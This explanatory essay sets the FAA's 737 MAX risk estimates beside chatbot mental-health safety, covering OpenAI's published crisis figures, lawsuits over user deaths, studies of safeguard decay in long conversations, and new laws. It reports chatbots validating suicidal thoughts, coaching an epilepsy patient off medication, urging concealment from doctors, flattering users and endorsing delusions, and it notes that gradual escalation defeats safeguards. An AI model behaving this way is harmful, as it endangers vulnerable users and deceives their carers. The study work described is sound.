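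In an emergency directive on November 7, the FAA told pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser checklist if the stabiliser moved by itself and any of nine other signs appeared. The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from a draft, and later explained that mentioning an unfamiliar system could confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Committee that the list of signs was too general to identify an MCAS failure and that the directive should have required training. Most MAX pilots first heard of MCAS after November 10, when Boeing described it to airlines that had been asking for information.

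At a meeting on November 27, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA assessed the risk to the fleet on December 3, and a review board in Seattle considered the result on December 11. At that point, the agency expected the fix by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

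Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after takeoff. Regulators in China, Britain, Germany and elsewhere had grounded the MAX by March 12, but the FAA said that evening that it had no basis to do so. It grounded the plane the next day, after Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in a position in which MCAS could activate. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later examined this delay, as *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports. According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the review found that the FAA had waited for more detailed data rather than overriding its own staff.

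### An estimate of 15 more crashes

The FAA produced its December estimate with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which estimates how many accidents a known defect will cause across a fleet. The main inputs that the House Committee describes are:

- a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, with a lifetime of 30 years
- a failure by one crew in 100 to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake
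- the death of everyone on board in a crash, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on the plane.

The FAA estimated that the 737 MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, if Boeing never fixed MCAS. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the estimate as 15.4 crashes over about 45 years.

The FAA had already concluded that Boeing must change the software, so it was deciding whether the planes could fly until the change was made, not whether to accept 15 crashes. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes how the agency makes such decisions. A board first determines whether a condition is unsafe, and can consider factors such as whether a single failure could be catastrophic. It then uses two TARAM figures to decide how urgent the fix is: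 the risk to the fleet over the next 90 days, and how long the planes can fly before the accumulated risk reaches a guideline.

Tolerating a known defect for a limited time can be reasonable, because grounding a fleet for every defect would be very disruptive and a few months of flying is a tiny part of a fleet's lifetime. Published figures allow a rough estimate of the risk for the MAX. A fleet of 4,800 planes flying for 30 years would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, while the 387 planes in service by March 2019 would have accumulated about 258 in the eight months from December to July. At the FAA's estimated crash rate, the chance of a crash in those eight months would have been about 3%.

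The same figures imply about 1,540 mistaken activations over the fleet's lifetime, since only one in 100 would end in a crash. About three of them would come before the fix. This agrees with Tangel and Pasztor (2019), who reported in the Wall Street Journal that the FAA's analysis had found a similar cockpit emergency likely within months. The agency therefore expected the software to fail again soon and the pilots to save the plane.

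The table gives the results for three assumptions about pilots.

| Crews who fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's lifetime | Chance of a crash in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 75% |

With a 45-year lifetime, the bottom figure would be 60% instead of 75%. Either way, the case for letting the planes fly depended almost entirely on the first column.

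### Reusing the assumption about pilots

By December 2018 the FAA had evidence against that assumption. MCAS had activated by mistake on two Lion Air flights, and one of the crews had failed to recover. At the December 2019 hearing, Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, pointed out that this was a 50% success rate, while the FAA had assumed 99%.

Two flights are far too few to establish a failure rate of 50%, and other crews might have handled mistaken activations that investigators never heard about. But if only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2%. An evaluator might have started out 95% confident in the 1-in-100 rate and 5% confident in a rate of 1 in 2. By the same reasoning as in the example of the mixed-up screening scores, these flights should have lowered the evaluator's confidence in the 1-in-100 rate to about 43%.

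The FAA's best reply is that the Lion Air pilots had received no warning. Later crews had the directive to remind them what to do, so they might plausibly have done much better, but nobody had measured how well warned crews would do. As late as 2023, the inspector general found that the FAA lacked "quantifiable human factors data", including on how pilots react to abnormal situations. The FAA and Boeing had planned to test pilot training for the new software in a simulator on March 13, 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash.

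TARAM takes the pilots' failure rate as an input, so its low result gave the FAA no additional reason to believe that pilots would cope. An analyst who enters 1 in 100 will get a low risk for the next few months whether or not pilots are that reliable. To defend the assumption, the FAA needed separate evidence, such as the response times of ordinary airline crews in a simulator with all the alarms going off.

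Trying less favourable inputs would at least have shown how much depended on the pilots. The National Academies found that the FAA compares only single best estimates with its risk guidelines, although its analysts sometimes test the effect of changing one input. If the plausible range extends above the guideline, the National Academies suggest collecting more data or giving more weight to other principles, such as having a backup for a safety function. On the MAX, the pilots were the only backup. These criticisms concern the FAA's general method, because the agency declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

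### The decision against the five questions

Boeing and the FAA had identified in advance the general risk that the stabiliser might move without a command, but they had not properly analysed the specific way it happened, with one faulty sensor activating MCAS repeatedly.

The estimated frequency was also too high. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. If each MAX flew 3,000 hours a year, the estimated 15.4 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years would equal one per 28 million flight hours, roughly 36 times the limit. The fleet had flown at most about a million hours before the first crash. At the limit, the chance of such a crash in that time would have been about 1 in 1,000.

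The safeguard had failed on flight 610 because the pilots did not stop the software in time. The pilots and conditions also differed from those Boeing had assumed. The crew had never heard of MCAS, and the FAA later acknowledged to Congress that the assumed response times did not reflect the full range of pilot experience around the world.

Whether accepting the risk was justified also depends on who understood it. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that the FAA's engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash and began asking Boeing detailed questions about it in January 2019. They had estimated its risk a month earlier. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. Passengers and crews, who bore the risk, did not know about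 it.

These answers were reason enough to reopen the safety argument in 2018, and the FAA began a review. By February 8, 2019, its Seattle office had drafted a report on the certification of MCAS. The reviewers found no violations by Boeing and listed some of the assumptions as matters for improvement that required no corrective action. But they were checking whether Boeing had complied with the rules, and a company can comply while relying on a false assumption. The planes also kept flying during the review, so reopening the argument did not protect passengers in the meantime.

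### The defence, and allowing for hindsight

According to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, Boeing said that it and the FAA had both followed rigorous safety processes and agreed to reinforce pilot procedures first and then update the software. Bahrami defended the decision by saying that aircraft designers routinely rely on pilots to deal with failures. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, told Congress that the agency had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. He later weakened this defence by writing that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down, and had determined by the time of the directive that the design had to change.

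According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA followed its usual process after the crashes, although that process had weaknesses. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, two senior Republicans on the House committee said that the FAA had also followed its certification process, and had relied on assumptions "that we now know must be reevaluated". Following the process is a fair defence of individual officials but a poor defence of the decision, because the process itself can be wrong.

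Hindsight makes the decision look worse. If the true chance of a crash before the fix was 3%, the FAA was probably right to expect none, and a bad outcome alone doesn't prove that the decision was bad. In the House Committee's report, Democratic staff accuse the FAA of gambling with public safety, based partly on a simulator test that Boeing apparently never disclosed to the agency. That test counts against Boeing much more than against the FAA.

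But the case against the FAA doesn't depend on the second crash, because its decision was already badly supported when it was made. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, told the Senate that people can argue about what Boeing and the FAA should have known before the Lion Air crash, but that afterwards "there is no excuse" (Stumo, 2020, *Statement of Michael Stumo*). He is right at least about the pilots' reliability. The FAA knew in December 2018 that a crew had failed to do what the safety argument required, and it had no measurements to show that its directive had solved the problem.

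Grounding the fleet was the safest option. At a minimum, the FAA could have named MCAS in its directive, required simulator training and tested ordinary crews before relying on them. It could also have stopped new deliveries, since each new plane added to the risk, and set a date after which the planes could not fly without the fix. The six weeks that Boeing had mentioned became eight months, and the fleet was still grounded in September 2020. The redesigned software compares both sensors and shuts off the automatic trim if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, so one false reading should no longer leave the crew struggling to control the plane.

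The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the work to return the MAX to service, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A company with a stake in the result should not be able to influence the only test of a disputed assumption.

### How far normalisation of deviance explains it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas damaged the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable to them, until a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan argued that people can come to treat a warning sign as normal without breaking any rules.

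Vaughan's account partly fits Boeing before the first crash. Boeing's engineers repeatedly recorded the 10-second simulator result over three years without acting on it, and they treated multiple activations as no worse than one. The later findings that nobody had broken a rule also fit her account.

The term fits the FAA's decision less well. Normalisation takes time and a run of apparent successes, but the FAA had about four months, and one of the two known activations had ended in a crash. The agency also told Boeing to fix the defect, so it did not treat it as normal. Its mistake was to trust an untested safeguard in the meantime. Bahrami came closer to normalising the danger in February 2019, when he told DeFazio that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Two months earlier, his own agency had estimated that there would be 15 more crashes without a fix.

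## Deaths of chatbot users and the failure rates developers publish

The FAA had an estimate of how many times the 737 MAX would crash if Boeing never fixed it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published figures on how many users show signs of a mental health crisis and how well its models respond. These figures don't include an estimate of how many users will die or a death rate that anybody judged tolerable beforehand, so there is no accepted rate to compare a user's death with.

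### What OpenAI measured

The figures come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025 after updating GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
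| Desired responses in difficult tests, earlier GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Desired responses in difficult tests, updated GPT-5 | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in undesired responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The first two rows come from real conversations. For suicide, the share of users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count and that its software flags some people who are not in danger. Suppose 0.1% of users are planning suicide, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms.

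The test scores come from more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category. Software graded the responses against OpenAI's written guides to desired behaviour. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from different models, and judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired responses about suicide than the older GPT-4o. A score of 91% looks more precise than the judgments behind it, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

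A year later, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* was still using the 0.15% figure. Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for severe "reality distortion potential" in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes the rates they found as comparable to OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. The Claude rate also measures worrying conversations, and nobody has used it to set a tolerable rate of harm.

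### Why a test score is not a rate of harm

The Decoder calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025 was about 1.2 million people. The updated GPT-5 failed 9% of the suicide tests. That rate can't be used to estimate how many of these suicidal users received a bad response each week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make its models fail. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

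The 65% fall does describe ordinary use, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. If ChatGPT had been responding badly to 10% of those 1.2 million people, the new rate would be 3.5%, or 42,000 people a week. If the starting rate had been 1%, it would now be 0.35%, or 4,200 people a week.

An undesired response also does not always cause an injury. It could be a reply that leaves out a crisis line or one that encourages a suicide. To estimate deaths, a researcher would need to know how many users are at risk, how often ChatGPT responds badly to them, and how often a bad response leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI has published an estimate of the first and a relative change in the second, but nothing on the third.

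Disclosing a risk doesn't make it acceptable, as the RotaShield label showed. Even if OpenAI published all three, it would still have to show how much ChatGPT helps people in crisis and why OpenAI could not reduce the rate further. The update suggests that the earlier rate was not the lowest achievable, since OpenAI cut undesired responses by about two-thirds in under three months.

### Adam Raine and safeguards that weaken

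Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts, sometimes discouraged him from seeking help and answered his questions about methods. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

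OpenAI denies that it caused his death and blames what it calls his misuse of the product. According to Hindustan Times, the company says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT* reports that the company says he had a history of depression and was taking medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts. No court has decided between these accounts.

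The 100 referrals are relevant but don't show that the safeguards worked. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 99% of messages from suicidal users, and that its failures are independent. A user who sends 200 such messages has an 87% chance of receiving at least one unsafe response. A developer could therefore report a 99% success rate per message even though most suicidal users who sent that many messages received an unsafe response.

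Failures may also become more likely as a conversation gets longer. When the Raines sued OpenAI, the company told the New York Times that ChatGPT's safeguards "work best in common, short exchanges" and can become less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) quotes the statement.

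OpenAI's statement describes a weakness that could affect anyone who has long conversations with ChatGPT. The company did not say that this had happened to Raine, and the statement doesn't establish what it knew before he died. Whoever wins the lawsuit, the statement is a reason to reopen any safety argument that relies on tests of short conversations, because it means the conditions of use differ from those tested.

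Misuse by the user may be a stronger defence in court than it is for the developer's safety argument. A developer can reasonably limit its claims to people who don't deliberately defeat the safeguards. But safeguards against suicide are meant to protect suicidal people, and some of them will push back when a chatbot refuses. A safety argument that excludes those who do leaves out much of the risk.

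### Bowen Wan and a harm outside the published categories

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had lived with epilepsy since she was 14. She began using ChatGPT in 2023 and was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week by 2025. Amazon told her in November 2025 that it was laying her off, and she worried that her seizure drug, lamotrigine, was slowing her speech and thinking. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing her dose. It called the idea reasonable and then produced schedules that cut the dose to zero within weeks.

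She died in February 2026. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 of her messages with ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026). The messages show that she raised concerns at least 158 times about reducing her epilepsy medication. ChatGPT sometimes told her to speak to a medical professional but often did not, even when she described worrying symptoms. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* reports that when she mentioned confusion, ChatGPT told her that her brain was returning to its own rhythm. Her neurologist told the New York Times that he would never have considered reducing the medication for a patient like her.

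According to the complaint her parents filed on October 27, 2026, the medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the level of lamotrigine in her body was one-fifth of the lower end of the therapeutic range. The parents allege that ChatGPT urged her to hide the plan from her doctors and that its advice caused her death. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI had not yet answered in court. The company called the case heartbreaking. It said she had used an older model, GPT-4o, and that newer models were better at recognising when someone needs urgent help.

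Sudden death in epilepsy also happens to people who take their medication, so the cause of death alone does not show that stopping hers killed her. The low drug level and the symptoms she described make that much more plausible. The chat records make it possible to trace ChatGPT's role more closely than in a case where the user merely had an account.

None of OpenAI's published rates clearly covers this harm. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Wan was suicidal, and a person can stop taking a drug without showing signs of psychosis or mania. Her heavy use might have counted as emotional reliance, but that category does not measure dangerous medical advice. A death like hers could still have occurred even if every response in the three categories had been perfect.

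Wan's case does not look like an isolated error, because ChatGPT supported the plan over many conversations. OpenAI had also acknowledged the weakness in long conversations more than five months before she died. In October 2025 it said it had begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. An investigator would want to know whether that system flagged Wan's messages and, if so, which model answered. If the system looked only for suicidal thoughts or delusions, it may have worked as designed and still missed her messages.

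Her parents' lawyers compare the case with OpenAI's treatment of copyright. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how models should behave, bans reproducing copyrighted text and doesn't let users override the ban, but it gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The comparison shows that OpenAI can set firm limits, but not that a similar ban on medication advice would be wise, since it might also block warnings about missed doses or dangerous drug combinations. A narrower rule against helping users plan how to stop a prescribed drug without a doctor would avoid much of that problem.

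### Testing long conversations

A chatbot bases each reply on its training and on as much of the conversation as it can still process. If a conversation proceeds for long enough as if a false belief were true, it can outweigh the training. Nicholls and colleagues point out that people who deliberately break a chatbot's safeguards exploit the same weakness by starting with harmless requests and escalating gradually. A distressed user may break the safeguards in the same way without meaning to.

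Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, tested the effect in December 2025. A researcher had played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier version of GPT-5. The team gave this conversation to five models as though each had written the chatbot's side. The models then responded to messages on topics such as stopping psychiatric medication or hiding beliefs from a doctor. Each model answered 12 of these messages under three conditions: with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. It answered four more with the full history only.

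Human raters scored each response from 0 to 3 on several behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. Risk behaviours included accepting the delusion or advising Lee to act on it, and safety behaviours included challenging it and suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1.60 | 0.64 |
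| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant (OpenAI) | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's average risk rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation. When Lee proposed stopping his medication in the full conversation, GPT-4o suggested consulting the prescriber but accepted that the drugs were dulling his perception of the simulation, and offered to help him record what he noticed without them. Wan's chats reportedly followed a similar pattern, with advice to see a doctor alongside support for stopping the drug. The researchers ran the test about two months before Wan died but did not publish it until April 2026.

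By contrast, the safety scores of the newer OpenAI model and Claude rose as the conversation grew longer. Luke Nicholls told 404 Media (*Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*) that this progress made it reasonable to hold developers to better safety practices. He has a good point, because a risk becomes harder to justify once somebody has shown how to reduce it, as with the longer gaps between natalizumab infusions.

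The study relied on only one invented user and usually one response per test, although repeated runs on two of the tests gave similar results. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises it for covering only five models and for letting the researcher adapt the script during the conversation.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the collection these transcripts come from, in which 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues replayed 589 excerpts to newer models and used software to judge each new reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the usual excerpt of up to 20 messages, and 41.1% of the time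 when the researchers added the preceding 350 messages.

These percentages are not rates of harm either. The researchers selected excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and the judging software matched human ratings only about 78% of the time. A reply can also fail to discourage self-harm without encouraging it. For example, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant cases and facilitated either in less than 1%.

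The two studies differ on whether newer models have overcome the problem. GPT-5.2 became safer as Lee's conversation went on, but GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions more often and discouraged violence less often when Moore and colleagues gave it more conversation history. One possible reason is that Lee's delusion was obvious by the end, while real conversations mix warning signs with ordinary talk. OpenAI says its updated GPT-5 remained more than 95% reliable in the company's own tests of difficult long conversations, but it did not publish enough detail to reconcile that figure with these results. Until someone reconciles them, developers should not assume that a model that does well in short tests will also protect people who talk to it for months.

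A chatbot can also behave differently in a laboratory test than in the product people use. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the excerpts, it facilitated harm in 6.7% of cases, compared with 11.7% for the original chatbots. The difference is partly because they had selected bad conversations, but the original products may also have had instructions or memories of earlier chats that the test left out. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's app with the interface that software developers use. One reviewer found that GPT-5 in the app "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence", which is hard to score as a success or a failure.

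### Evidence of benefit

The experiments offer some evidence that chatbots can help. When Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as real and offered to help him explain that his thoughts had become frightening and he needed support. Claude urged him to call someone he trusted or a crisis line. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that chatbots can provide easily accessible social support.

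However, the experiments measured only what chatbots write, not whether a person in crisis recovered. A response can also follow safety guidance and still drive someone away. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 firmly rejected a user's belief that the model was conscious but acknowledged the user's distress only as a reason to seek professional help. Clinical guidelines treat warmth as essential to keeping the trust of people with delusions.

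Lives that chatbots save are harder to notice than deaths. When a user abandons a suicide plan after a conversation, there is no lawsuit, and usually nobody else learns of it. Court cases alone are therefore a poor basis for judging ChatGPT, but OpenAI still cannot justifiably claim a benefit that nobody has measured. The robotaxi companies' criterion of positive risk balance would require figures for both lives saved and deaths.

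### How many users would die anyway

Many ChatGPT users will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. Nicholls and colleagues cite a figure of more than 900 million ChatGPT users. At the global rate, about 81,000 of those users would die by suicide each year, or more than 1,500 a week. They also report that one-sixth of the world's population had adopted generative AI by late 2025. That is more than 1.3 billion people, of whom about 120,000 would die by suicide each year at the same rate.

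This estimate is rough. The global rate includes young children, who rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT. Suicide rates also differ greatly between countries, many of which record suicides incompletely. ChatGPT's users change from week to week and may be healthier or more distressed than average. The estimate also counts people who used ChatGPT only for recipes or homework.

The number of ChatGPT users who die by suicide does not show how many of those deaths ChatGPT caused. If ChatGPT increased suicides among its users by 1%, there would be about 810 more deaths a year, a terrible harm. But if the users' underlying suicide rate were 10 per 100,000 instead of 9, there would be 9,000 more deaths a year without any effect from ChatGPT. The uncertainty about the expected number of deaths is therefore much larger than the harm a researcher would be looking for, and a 1% reduction would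 be just as hard to detect.

The number of lawsuits can't settle the question either. Like voluntary reports of drug reactions, lawsuits include only cases that somebody noticed and connected to the product. Some families may never see the chat records, and others may blame a chatbot for a death that would have happened anyway.

Researchers face the same difficulty with delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calls the condition "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that chatbots cause it. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that doctors have seen heavy chatbot use among patients with emerging psychosis, but that causation may be difficult to infer from this. People may talk to chatbots more because they are becoming ill.

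The 81,000 suicides expected from the background rate are relevant only to claims about how many deaths ChatGPT causes or prevents overall. They have no bearing on whether a safeguard failed when a chatbot encouraged someone to die.

### Data that could separate cause from coincidence

Researchers could compare the chat records of users who died by suicide with those of similar users who did not, as Murphy and colleagues did with infants in their study of the rotavirus vaccine. They would need to match people by age, country, earlier mental illness and how distressed they were before the conversations. If those who died had received harmful responses more often, that would be evidence of an effect, though unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The lawsuits can't provide this comparison because they contain records only from people who came to harm.

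Releasing a new safeguard gradually would give stronger evidence. OpenAI could randomly choose which users receive it first and compare the groups before everyone has it. Suppose each group contains 500,000 users who have shown signs of suicidal planning, and 1 in 500 would normally die within a year. The group without the safeguard would have about 1,000 deaths. If the safeguard prevented 10% of deaths, the other group would have about 900. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

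It would be unethical to withhold a safeguard for a year while believing it would save lives, so a real comparison would have to be shorter. It could count suicide attempts and emergency visits, which are more common than deaths. Researchers would need to link accounts to health and death records, which raises serious privacy concerns. OpenAI should not be the only one to analyse the results. But the company has 1.2 million flagged users a week, so a shortage of cases is probably not the main obstacle.

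A study limited to suicides would miss deaths like Wan's. To study those, researchers would need different records, including prescriptions, drug levels and the chatbot's advice before a patient changed a dose.

### The lawsuits

On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The judge paused the cases until a coordination trial judge took over. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion had discussed eight cases, five of them over deaths, and the youngest people who died were Adam Raine, 16, and Amaurie Lacey, 17. The judge considered the cases similar enough to manage together but made no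 finding that ChatGPT caused a death.

In April 2026, in another procedural ruling, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg continue a separate lawsuit against OpenAI. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the case overlapped with one in state court on behalf of his mother's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge found the cases different enough for this one to proceed, since what caused the mother's death may differ from what caused her son's.

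On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits that it expected to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family says he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The plaintiffs in the other two say ChatGPT caused psychosis from which they are recovering. Wan's parents sued 11 days later. Eight states also sued that month, accusing OpenAI of harming children. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the states filed separately.

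In November OpenAI was also defending lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada. It told a federal court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The court could accept this argument without deciding whether ChatGPT's safeguards worked.

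## Pressure to act after a chatbot user's death

Suppose a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, and the developer's tests show the same rate of bad responses as before. One death among hundreds of millions of users can't noticeably change that rate. The developer should still investigate, but if it finds nothing new, the case for changing the product isn't obvious.

Companies and governments have made many changes since the first lawsuits over such deaths, usually without claiming that failures had become more common.

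### What they did and the reasons they gave

| Date | Action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI announces new safeguards for ChatGPT | Recent cases, with a revised claim about long conversations |
| September 11, 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into seven companies | Possible effects on children; one commissioner cites a single case |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | Helping families; no case, new data or revised claim |
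| October 13, 2025 | California enacts SB 243 | A lack of safeguards |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI reports on its updated GPT-5 | New data |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | Questions about teenagers' use of chatbots; no new data |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages | Protecting teenagers and giving adults more freedom |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Low use and better successors |
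| May 14, 2026 | OpenAI reports on detecting risk that builds up over time | New data |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Learning and stronger protection; no case |
| September 10, 2026 | California enacts Adam's Law | Protecting children |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | An alleged pattern of harm and misleading safety claims |
| October 28, 2026 | New York restricts companion chatbots | Protecting children; supporters cite suicides |

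OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day that Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It had planned to wait for its next major update, but went ahead early because of "recent heartbreaking cases". It also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which is the closest any of these announcements came to a revised safety claim. The cases explain the timing better than the content. A week later, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had started work on family features earlier that year. It also planned to send some conversations that showed acute distress to slower models, because its tests had found that these models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

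The parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. If the software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and may alert the parents. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) mentions no death, but a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *OpenAI launches parental controls in ChatGPT* (2025), linked the launch to the Raine lawsuit. A company being sued has an obvious motive not to connect a product change with a death, so its stated reason may be incomplete.

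Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, also faced several lawsuits. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited minors to two hours a day and then reduced the limit until the ban took effect. The company said it was acting because of "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology, according to The American Bazaar, but it did not claim to have measured a higher rate of harm.

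OpenAI handled GPT-4o differently. It removed the model when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after paying users objected. Some had become attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Paying users could still choose GPT-4o for another five and a half months, although OpenAI was by then redirecting some sensitive conversations to other models.

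When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final withdrawal on January 29, it said that only 0.1% of users chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. It mentioned neither a death nor a safety finding. Bowen Wan died on or about February 12, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, so her death can't have prompted the announcement two weeks earlier. With GPT-4o, OpenAI let customers' preferences outweigh an unfavourable measurement, rather than overreacting to one death as people often worry developers will.

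### Inquiries, lawsuits and new laws

The FTC (2025) opened its inquiry under a power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Commissioner Mark Meador cited Adam Raine's death when the inquiry opened. A single case is enough reason for an inquiry, since the purpose is to collect the data that a single case lacks.

California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The California Legislature justified the bill as filling a regulatory gap. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, campaigned for it. According to a later analysis by the Legislature, the bill lost some support because legislators replaced independent audits with self-reporting. From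 July 2027, companies must report their suicide protocols to the state every year, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows. People injured by a violation can seek damages of at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

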